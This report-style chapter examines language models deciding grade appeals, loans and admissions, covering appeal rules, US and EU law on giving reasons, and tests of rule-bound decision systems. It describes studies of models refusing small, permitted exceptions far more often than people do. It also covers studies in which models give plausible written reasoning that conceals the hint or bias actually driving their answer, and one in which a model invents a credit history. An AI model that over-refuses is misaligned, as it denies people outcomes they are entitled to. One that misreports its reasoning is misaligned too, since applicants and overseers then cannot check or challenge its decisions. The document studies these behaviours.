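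## Grade appeals: evidence, hardship and exceptions

Universities usually have weeks to decide a grade appeal, so unlike triage nurses, they can wait for documents they request. Many will reconsider a result because of illness or bereavement if students can show what happened and explain why they did not report it sooner. The hardship experiment used much simpler rules, but the models still had more trouble with changed evidence in appeals than in loan and triage cases.

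### How appeals work

In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), an independent body that reviews such disputes. The OIA's *Handling complaints and academic appeals* (2022) lists the usual grounds for an appeal:

- an irregularity in the assessment procedure
- bias, or a reasonable perception of bias
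- personal circumstances that affected the student's performance and that the student, for good reason, did not disclose in time
- a challenge to the university's decision on an earlier request to consider such circumstances, if the student had no other way to appeal it

Most universities do not let students challenge academic judgment, which includes the examiners' view of how good the work is. A student therefore cannot appeal just because they think an essay deserved a higher mark. The guidance lets universities write their own rules, but the OIA draws on it when reviewing complaints.

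According to the OIA's *Annual Report 2025*, students brought 4,234 complaints that year, and 42% of them were about academic appeals. In most of those, the student believed that personal circumstances had affected their learning or performance. An appeals officer who ignored hardship, as the loan underwriter must, would miss the main issue in most of these cases.

The OIA's *Requests for additional consideration* describes the aim of appeals of this kind as giving students a fair chance to reach the academic standard without lowering it. A student who successfully appeals because they were ill on the day of an exam might take it later, but would not normally receive a more generous mark.

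The OIA recommends that universities complete the formal stage of an appeal and any internal review within 90 calendar days. Universities also set deadlines for students, which they should apply flexibly when a student has a good reason, normally supported by evidence, for being late. In one of the OIA's examples, a student with mental health difficulties misses exams and then appeals late, and the disability support team confirms that the student's disability makes deadlines hard to meet. The university has to consider whether its procedure disadvantages the student and whether to accept the late appeal, which a model could not do if it only compared the appeal date with the deadline.

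### What counts as proof

The experiment's rubric does not allow approval based solely on a personal narrative. The OIA's *Evidence and self-certification* instead treats a student's statement about what happened as evidence. Universities may ask for more evidence, but the request should be proportionate. A student who wants to repeat a year might need detailed documents, while one who missed an exam because of a stomach bug might only need to report it.

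A student's own statement is sometimes enough evidence, even in a serious case. The OIA describes a student who left an abusive partner shortly before exams and had not recently seen a doctor or contacted a support service. The university accepted the student's account and deferred the exams. That account alone could not have met the evidence requirement in the experiment's rubric.

The OIA advises that asking a bereaved student for a death certificate may be insensitive. Universities should normally consider alternatives such as a funeral order of service, an obituary, or a letter from a tutor, relative or friend. If a student's brother or sister died just before the exams, the university should normally accept without proof that this affected the student. If the death happened some time ago, it may reasonably ask for evidence of a continuing effect.

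A doctor's note written several weeks after an illness and based only on the student's account may carry less weight than one written during the illness. But some students have a good reason for late evidence. A student with depression, for example, may not recognise the symptoms until a diagnosis months later.

Universities differ in which grounds and evidence they accept. Under the University of Bristol's *Appeals based on undisclosed exceptional circumstances*, an appeal will usually succeed if a diagnosis after the deadline explains why the student could not submit the right form. It will usually fail if the student did not know about the deadline, did not want to share personal circumstances, or was bereaved more than three months before the deadline. Oxford Brookes University is unlikely to accept self-certification where its exceptional circumstances rules require evidence, but it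 may accept a police report, or a news report of extreme transport problems. A model therefore needs the rules of the university concerned, because a general idea of what universities accept could lead it to the wrong answer.

No university appears to have announced that it uses a language model to decide grade appeals, as distinct from marking work, though some could be doing so without saying so. Oakland University's *OU Guidelines* allow AI to support decisions about students but not to make the final ones. The OIA receives few complaints about AI and misconduct, and almost all of them concern students' own use of AI.

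### A rubric with gaps

Chun and Elkins report that in four loan and triage cases, the models passed 97% to 100% of the positive controls, which are tests with changed evidence. The models passed only 44.1% in the late exam appeal and 55.3% in the failed upload appeal. The overall rate of 82.2% is roughly the average of these six cases, so the other three, including the one with the roommate's letter, apparently had no positive controls. If the six cases had about the same number of tests each, the two appeals accounted for more than 90% of the failures.

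Chun and Elkins attribute the failures to difficulty interpreting the rules on documents. That is plausible, but the rules themselves are part of the difficulty, and some of what they count as failures may have been defensible readings of the rules.

In the failed upload case, the designated answer is "approve" because the system log documents a technical failure, but no rule mentions technical failures. The rules ask for outside verification of a late appeal, such as a medical note or a dean's letter, and for the assignment or a timestamped draft. A careful reader could go either way on several points:

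| Point in dispute | Case for approval | Case for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the log is outside verification | The note and the letter are only examples, and the student did not write the log | Both examples come from a person who can vouch for the student |
| Whether the appeal includes the work | A failed upload suggests that the student had a file ready | The log is neither the assignment nor a draft |
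| Whether a technical failure justifies approval | Nothing in the rules excludes it | The rules give no such ground |

The strongest argument for denial is that the published summary of the case does not mention a copy of the assignment. A log can record a failed upload without showing that the file contained finished work. A sensible officer would ask the student to send the assignment, but the models could only approve or deny the appeal.

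The log is also supposed to count under the rubric while the roommate's letter is not, although both come from outside the student and neither is a medical note or a dean's letter. A reader could explain the difference by assuming that verification must come from a source with no personal loyalty to the student. That principle is reasonable, but the rubric does not state it, and real procedures do not always follow it. For example, the OIA advises that a friend's letter can support a claim of bereavement.

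Chun and Elkins do not say which fact they changed in the late exam case, but the obvious change would be to add a doctor's note with a suitable date. Although the note would satisfy the verification rule, the student would still need a completed assignment or a draft, which someone who missed an ordinary exam could hardly have. If the test worked this way and the file contained no such work, a model that still denied the appeal failed the test even though it followed the printed rules.

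The article prints two versions of the rubric, which adds to the uncertainty. The version in the sample prompt omits the medical note and the dean's letter, and it requires a document "dated within 2 business days" without specifying the event it counts from. Under that wording, a model could more easily accept the system log, but it would also have less reason to reject the roommate's evidence.

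The models seem to have settled these questions differently. Across all the tests, DeepSeek V3 passed 94.8% and Grok 4.1 Fast passed 66.4%. A model that passed every loan and triage test but failed every appeals test would score about 66.7%, so Grok probably failed nearly all the changed appeals, while DeepSeek passed most of them. Yet the two models agreed on every decision in the published comparison, so a university that tried only the original files would not have seen this disagreement.

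Real policies can close such gaps by stating which circumstances they accept. The University of Oxford, for example, accepts academic or administrative difficulties outside the student's control as grounds for extensions and missed exams. A failed upload would seem to qualify if the university's system was at fault.

### When people would make an exception

No rubric can list every ground for appeal, so an officer will sometimes face a case in which following the written rule seems foolish. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compares how people and language models respond to such cases. It uses ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it, and varies the size of the breach over six levels.

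Two of the scenarios concern universities. In one, a professor has announced that papers are due at noon, with no extensions or exceptions. A student who took "12pm" to mean midnight submits between half an hour and ten and a half hours late. In the other, an admissions officer is not allowed to accept anyone who scored below 1000 on the SAT, a US admissions test. An otherwise exceptional applicant scored between 490 and 990 after falling ill on test day, has a doctor's note, and could not afford to retake it.

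The researchers recruited 303 people in the United States, who answered all ten scenarios at one randomly chosen level each. About 50 people therefore judged each version. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same questions. People were often willing to bend the policy when the breach was small:

| Request | People who granted it |
|---|---|
| Buy flour for a friend's cake at one cent over the friend's $10 limit | 92.3% |
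| Drive through a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give immediate food stamps to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

The models refused most requests whatever the size of the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

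The difference is large, but people's answers were less orderly than they appear in the published charts. After seeing the results, the researchers rearranged the levels so that human refusals fell steadily from one level to the next. The new order puts the paper submitted at 12:30pm among the less acceptable ones, below the one submitted at 6:30pm. Each version got about 50 answers, so this placement is probably due to chance.

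Whether the models were wrong depends on the scenario. The friend who set the $10 limit almost certainly wants the flour, so refusing to spend another cent defeats the purpose of the errand. In another scenario, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) accepted the return, and they may not have broken the policy, since the shirt was still in the condition it arrived in.

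The case for an exception is weaker when the decision-maker did not write the rule. Professors can waive deadlines they set, but an admissions officer or a welfare counselor may have no authority to move a cutoff. In the lending scenario, the bank requires a credit score of 580, and an otherwise exceptional applicant has 579 because of economic hardship. Refusal was the correct answer for a similar applicant, with a score of 672, in the hardship experiment. In the lending scenario, a model that always refuses counts as misaligned to the extent that people approve the loan.

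DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that following rules strictly may be better where exceptions have legal consequences, and that professionals might be stricter than their lay participants. Their results are good evidence that these models are more rigid than ordinary people, but they don't establish that a university should want its appeals officer to decide as the participants did.

### Prompts and training on human explanations

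The researchers first tried to make four models more flexible by prompting them to reason as consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, or to use an ethics of duty or virtue. The models used the language of these theories but mostly kept refusing. For example, GPT-4o, when asked to think about consequences, declined to buy the flour because the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

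Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step slightly narrowed the average gap between its refusal rate and people's, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of scenario versions with a significant difference also fell, from 60 to 51, but the researchers describe only 10 runs per version with this prompt, compared with 1,000 without it. Differences are harder to detect in smaller samples, so the second drop may not be real.

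Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned separate versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to a single scenario. Some versions learned only from "yes" or "no", while others also learned from the person's explanation, such as that the flour cost only a penny more. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

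| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues emphasize the value of explanations, but only their GPT-4o results support that conclusion. GPT-4o improved more after training on 50 answers with explanations than on 303 without them, whereas Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The GPT-4o results also cover fewer scenarios, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets.

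The last row is the most surprising because a model trained on one scenario moved closer to human judgment on the other nine. Gemini came closer on those nine than on the one it was trained on. To check whether the models had only learned to say yes more often, the researchers shuffled the six levels in every possible order. The trained models matched people best when the levels were correctly paired, so they had learned something about the size of the breach as well as a general leniency.

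This transfer is also a hazard for an institution with several sets of rules. A university might train a model to forgive a paper that is half an hour late and find that the model has also become more lenient about admissions cutoffs or unpaid fees. The nine other scenarios in the test included the bank's minimum credit score, so the training could loosen a rule that an institution wants to keep. The university should test such a model before using it, both on the cases that prompted the training and on rules that allow no exceptions.

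### Admissions, where hardship counts

Many US colleges use holistic review, in which admissions staff weigh grades and test scores together with activities and background, so they can consider an applicant's circumstances without breaking a rule. The advocacy group Student Defense (2026) reports that admissions offices are increasingly using AI for administrative tasks as budgets shrink and applications grow.

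In *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested how four small open models make college admissions decisions. They generated 30,000 fictional applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family backgrounds were correlated roughly as they are among real applicants. Across 4.8 million prompts, the models admitted or rejected applicants on behalf of 60 real colleges.

Academic performance mattered a great deal, but so did two signs of disadvantage. One was eligibility for a fee waiver, which depends on low income, and the other was being in the first generation of a family to attend college. The researchers measured each effect as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection. Llama rejected almost everyone, so the comparison covers three models:

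| Characteristic | Odds of admission multiplied by |
|---|---|
| One step up on a five-step scale of academic performance | 2.45 to 2.94 |
| Eligible for a fee waiver | 1.59 to 4.15 |
| First generation to attend college | 1.89 to 10.30 |
| One step up on a five-step scale of neighborhood income | 1.03 to 1.08 |

For an applicant with a 20% chance of admission (odds of 0.25), being a first-generation student raises the odds to 0.47 and the chance to 32% at the low end of the range. At the high end, the odds rise to 2.58 and the chance to 72%. The high end comes from Qwen, which gave first-generation status more weight than two steps of academic performance.

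Favoring disadvantaged applicants is broadly consistent with holistic review, but the prompts did not say how much background should count, so the size of the preference came from the models. Nghiem and colleagues note that US colleges overwhelmingly rate grades, test scores and activities as important or very important, but typically list first-generation status only as something they consider. The study also found that the models sometimes rejected strong applicants who had no sign of hardship, which does not fit the guidelines for holistic review.

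Small changes to the prompt had large effects. At the less selective colleges, Gemma admitted 74.2% of applicants when the prompt gave a range for the college's acceptance rate, and 33.3% when it gave the exact figure. Llama no longer rejected nearly every applicant when the researchers asked for a justification of up to five sentences.

According to the abstract, asking for reasons amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but in the main statistical analysis the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status generally became weaker. Asking for reasons did lead the models to accept some disadvantaged applicants they had at first rejected, which may be what the abstract means. The overall effect is the better guide to how a model would treat applicants as a group.

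Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified 60,000 of the models' explanations by the factors they cited. When an applicant was not a first-generation student or did not qualify for a fee waiver, the explanations that mentioned this typically counted it against the applicant. A human reader might give extra credit to a student who did well despite poverty without marking down a student who was never poor. Both practices can lead to the same result when places are limited, but marking a student down for not having been poor is much harder to defend to that student.

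The profiles contained no essays, so the study measured how recorded facts affected the models' decisions, but not how a moving personal story would. The models were also small, and background may affect larger models' decisions differently. A college that wanted to use any model for this work would first have to decide how much a fee waiver should count, because its effect differed greatly among these three models.

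## The legal duty to give reasons, and whether a model's reasons meet it

In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan has to give its reasons. Students and patients often have no right to reasons, or have one that depends on the country and on how much of the decision a machine made. When an institution uses a language model to decide, the model can easily give a good reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

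### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A notice of refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days of the notice, the lender must provide them within 30 days of receiving the request.

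A lender's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score on its scoring system. In the hardship experiment, the model had to cite the label of the rule it applied. That label would help an auditor, but a lender that gave only the label in its notice would just be citing its own policy.

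The applicant with a score of 672 is refused automatically because the score is below the lender's cutoff. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial, which here is the credit score. But "credit score too low" is very close to the kind of statement that is insufficient under the regulation, and it doesn't tell the applicant what to fix.

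In the commentary's example, a lender that refuses an application because the credit history contains delinquent debts must name those debts as the reason in its notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it, but this disclosure does not satisfy Regulation B. A lender whose rule is just a cutoff may therefore struggle to write a notice that is both accurate and specific.

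The commentary requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But a lender with a scoring system can't omit a principal reason, even if its link to credit risk is obscure.

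### Where a language model fits in Regulation B

Regulation B recognizes two kinds of credit evaluation system. The first, a statistically sound scoring system, must draw on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The CFPB's definitions class every other system as "judgmental". That would almost certainly include a general-purpose language model with a list of rules in its prompt, just as it includes a human loan officer's evaluation.

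This classification doesn't make the model unlawful. According to BankersOnline, a compliance site for banks, the definition of a sound scoring system matters only for whether the system may consider an applicant's age. But the commentary on reasons uses the same distinction. In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", which is hard to apply if no person reviewed the file. The duty to give reasons still applies, because ECOA and Regulation B cover "all methods of credit evaluation", according to the commentary published by the Federal Reserve.

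Some lenders combine a conventional scoring model with a language model. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but fails a judgmental review, the reasons must come from the review, even if both stages considered the same factors. The lender therefore can't use reasons from its scoring model to explain a refusal that came from the language model.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately describe the actual ones. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing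 Law*, objected that the bureau had gone beyond the law and created uncertainty.

The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders lost an official interpretation, but the regulation did not change. The requirement to describe the factors "actually considered or scored" is in the commentary, and the 2023 circular only quoted it. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still violates Regulation B, although the bureau may now be less likely to pursue the violation.

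CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule, made a bigger change by ending ECOA liability for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

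The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued on May 27 to overturn the rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

The three changes make a lender's stated reasons more important, although none of them concerns the duty to give reasons. Applicants who can't challenge the overall pattern of a model's decisions must show that the lender treated them differently because of a characteristic such as race, and the stated reason is often their first evidence. Mortgage applicants can also challenge the overall pattern, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such disparate-impact claims.

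Some of the mortgage audit results might be illegal even without disparate impact. Under the commentary on Regulation B's definitions, a lender may not discriminate because of the race of other residents in the property's neighborhood. A lender whose model refused more applications from neighborhoods with a high stated minority share, as some models did in the neighborhood audit, would have trouble arguing that its policy was neutral.

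### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to the high-risk uses of AI listed in its Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, evaluating learning outcomes and triaging emergency patients. On May 22, 2026, the European Commission concluded in its first review that the list needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

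Grade appeals fit the Act's list least well. The list covers models that evaluate learning outcomes, such as one that marks essays. A university could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover a model that decides whether a doctor's note excuses a late exam, because that model judges the student's evidence. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided they don't profile people. A tool that finds the documents enclosed with a hardship letter might qualify, but one that rates the applicant would not.

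Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the bank, hospital or university that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right still applies if an employee approved the output. It is an open question whether a "main element" must be something that drove the system's output, as Regulation B more clearly requires.

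It is also unclear when this right begins. An amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements.

A refused borrower probably can't yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86. That right covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that makes the Annex III systems high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, so Section 1 doesn't apply to the Annex III systems until December 2027. A court might see it differently, because Article 86 itself is in a different chapter, which applies from the general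 date of August 2, 2026. On a literal reading, the right already exists.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European borrowers already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

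A lender that has an employee sign each refusal may still be subject to Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that an applicant would repay, and a bank that received this score refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably cover a language model's recommendation if underwriters almost always accepted it.

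In February 2025, the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, because the customer must be able to understand the explanation. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

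The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender can test such a statement. If it tells the applicant with a score of 672 that 680 would have led to approval, it can check by submitting the same file with the higher score.

### Triage software in the United States

US device law gives an emergency patient no comparable right to learn why software placed them at level 3. It is more concerned with whether the clinician can check the software. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

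- It does not process medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record.
- It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Triage software is likely to have trouble meeting the last condition, independent review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasoned in its 2022 guidance that a professional making a time-critical decision is unlikely to have time for one. The agency relaxed its guidance in January 2026, notably for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But the statute itself requires independent review, and guidance cannot change that. Software that advises patients directly can't use this exemption.

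A nurse who reads "level 2: new confusion" can check whether the patient is confused. If so, the rating is justified, but the nurse still doesn't know whether the confusion led the model to choose level 2 or whether the model chose it for another reason and then cited the confusion. If there was another reason, the model might rate the next patient level 2 for that same reason, even if that patient isn't confused.

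### Valid reasons and faithful reasons

A reason is valid if it supports the outcome under the rules, and faithful if it produced the outcome. "The credit score is below 680" is a valid reason to refuse the applicant who scored 672, however the lender reached its decision. It is faithful only if the lender refused because of the score.

A reason can also be faithful without being valid. An underwriter who admits to refusing a loan because the applicant is ill has broken the lender's rules but explained the decision honestly, so the applicant can challenge it. A valid but unfaithful reason is harder to challenge because it looks correct.

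Suppose the letter in the loan file says that the applicant is being treated for a serious illness. The rules exclude the letter, but a model might take the illness as a sign that the applicant will soon lose income, refuse the loan for that reason, and cite the score instead. The lender can check for this by submitting four otherwise identical versions of the file. The table shows the decisions to expect under four explanations of the refusal.

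| Version of the file | Score alone decides | Illness alone decides | Either is enough to refuse | Refuses only if both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 672, illness mentioned | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Score 700, illness mentioned | Approve | Deny | Deny | Approve |
| Score 672, no illness mentioned | Deny | Approve | Deny | Approve |
| Score 700, no illness mentioned | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |

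Changing one fact at a time can show which explanation is right, since all of them lead to a refusal for the original file in the first row. If raising the score reverses the decision and deleting the illness does not, the score caused the refusal and the stated reason is faithful. If only deleting the illness reverses the decision, the stated reason is valid but unfaithful.

When a low credit score and an illness are each enough for a refusal, changing only one of them doesn't reverse the decision. A tester who only deleted the illness from the original file would wrongly conclude that it has no effect on the model's decisions. The applicant might spend a year raising the score to 700, apply again with the same letter mentioning the illness, and be refused again. The lender would discover the problem only by testing the effect of the illness in a file that otherwise deserves approval.

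Hardship pleas call for the opposite test, in files that the rules require the lender to refuse.

The lender would compare approval rates. Suppose it runs each version 100 times and gets no approvals at a score of 672, with or without the illness. At 700, it gets 60 approvals with the illness and 98 without. The score clearly affects the decision, but mentioning the illness also lowers the approval rate for qualified applicants by 38 percentage points. The refusals at 700 are the most troubling because the rules supply no valid reason for them, so the model has to make one up. The finance model in the neighborhood audit may have done something similar when it cited a credit history it had not been given.

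These comparisons identify facts that change the outcome, but they can miss a factor that pushes the model towards refusal without ever changing the decision. Missing such a factor could matter under Regulation B, which refers to the factors actually considered, but a factor that never changes a decision is unlikely to be a principal reason.

### Language models as explainers of credit models

A lender might let a conventional credit model decide and use a language model only to explain the decision. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained two conventional models on 39,239 loans, each described by 24 features such as income, loan amount and recent credit inquiries.

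One was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and can capture interactions between features. For XGBoost, the researchers estimated each feature's contribution with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. Each loan therefore had a reference ranking of the features that mattered most to each model's prediction.

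GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to copy these rankings for 500 loans. They made one mistake in 3,000 replies, when Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of a delinquency feature. Even a mistake that small could make a notice of refusal inaccurate.

The language models did far worse without the rankings. They were given the borrower's data and the predicted chance of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most to that prediction. The table shows the average share of the reference top four that they named.

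| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would find 16.7% of the top four on average (4 ÷ 24). Without examples, Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression, and Claude named none of the top four features for 381 of the 500 loans. Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. Those ideas may be sensible guesses about why lenders refuse people, but they don't explain why a particular lender refused a particular applicant.

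The reference rankings include features that helped the applicant, while a notice would need only those that counted against the applicant. For the applicant with the lowest predicted risk in the logistic regression, the top feature was an annual income of $6 million. SHAP values are also estimates, and Geng and colleagues caution that agreement with them does not make an explanation faithful or legally sufficient. Even so, the gap between copying and guessing is so large that a lender should give the language model the features' actual contributions and use the model only to put them into plain English.

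### Whether written reasoning reflects the decision

When a language model makes the decision itself, the lender has no such list and may be tempted to rely on the model's written reasoning instead. Several experiments have tested this kind of reasoning by adding something to a prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In one test from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

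Newer models that write long reasoning before they answer are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but still not reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models exam questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

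Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions instead, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both must be wrong at least once, though both of its arguments can sound convincing. The researchers found evidence of such rationalization in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

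METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that reasoning models almost always revealed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without written reasoning. This is encouraging for a grade appeal with several conflicting documents, but less so for a loan, because a model can determine that 672 is less than 680, or be influenced by the word "illness", without writing anything down.

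All of these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and none of the experiments involved lending rules. The closest evidence from rule-bound decisions comes from the January version of the hardship experiment, where the explanations for changed decisions never used the stories' vocabulary. If a story caused some of those changes, the explanations would not have helped anyone find out.

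The reasons people give have the same weakness, as the war crimes experiment suggested. But a lender can have a model decide the same file four times with no memory of the earlier versions, which it can't do with a loan officer, so it has less excuse for accepting the model's stated reason without checking it.

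## Building and testing a decision system that must cite rules

An institution can avoid some unfaithful reasons by limiting what it asks the model to do. A lender could let the model decide, have it only extract the facts for ordinary code to compare with the lending limits, or have it only draft a recommendation for an underwriter.

The applicant has a credit score of 672, a monthly income of $5,000 and monthly debt payments of $1,925. The hardship letter might also mention a score of 700 before some hospital bills and monthly pay of $4,500 in an earlier job.

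### One loan file, three designs

If the model decides, it processes the rules, the facts and the letter together, so the story in the letter can affect the decision directly. Chun and Elkins found almost no such effect in clear cases, but this design gives the lender no intermediate step to check. The record contains only the prompt and the reply, and the rule cited in the reply may not have produced the decision. The model may also have to calculate the debt ratio from a list of payments. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that a single model can miss violations when it has to derive the decisive fact instead of reading it.

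*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) describes a version of the second design, in which a language model identifies the relevant facts and a separate logic program applies the rule. For this lender, the rule fits on one line:

approve if score ≥ 680 and debt payments ÷ income ≤ 0.40 and income mismatch ≤ 0.05

The code has no input for distress, but the model can still extract a wrong number from the letter. If it extracts the old score of 700, the code approves the loan. If it extracts the old pay of $4,500, the debt ratio comes out at 42.8%, and the code correctly refuses the loan for the low score but also wrongly cites excessive debt.

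A prototype at Erste Bank, an Austrian bank, made a similar mistake when checking corporate loan applications against the bank's policy (Voboril, 2026, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*). It failed to report that a new loan lacked covenants (promises by the borrower, such as keeping certain financial ratios) because the file still listed a previous loan's covenants.

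Of the three designs, this one can leave the most useful record because it can save each extracted value, the page it came from, the version of the rules, and the result of each comparison. A reviewer can then check the credit score of 672 against the credit report in seconds.

In the third design, the underwriter may read the letter and feel sorry for the applicant. An underwriter who never opens it may still read a draft that says the applicant "narrowly missed the required score after a serious illness." This story can influence the decision most if the rules let a senior underwriter approve a near miss for good cause. The lender should keep the draft, the final decision, and an explanation of any change. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the reason in the refusal notice came from the underwriter or the model. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Regulation B assumes lenders write their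 own reasons, and list as an open question who is accountable when a lender relies on another company's model.

### Mistakes in reading the file

Moving the thresholds into code helps only if the model extracts the facts correctly. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 47 questions that loan officers ask about bank statements and application forms, such as which deposits count as large. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. Newer models may do better, but many of the errors came from missing industry knowledge that a lender would have to supply to any model. For example, Gemini treated all wire transfers as international.

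A reply in the right format can still contain wrong values. In *ExtractBench* (2026), models had to fill in 13 fields from each credit agreement. Only 56.3% of the fields passed, with unusable replies counted as failures.

Names can also influence the extracted facts before any lending rule applies. Toles and colleagues added deposits from people and companies with English or non-English names, then asked models which deposits could be foreign. On average, the models listed 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. A lender that asked for extra paperwork on every listed deposit would burden some applicants because of who had paid them, even if its approval code was neutral.

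### Whether fixed thresholds need a language model

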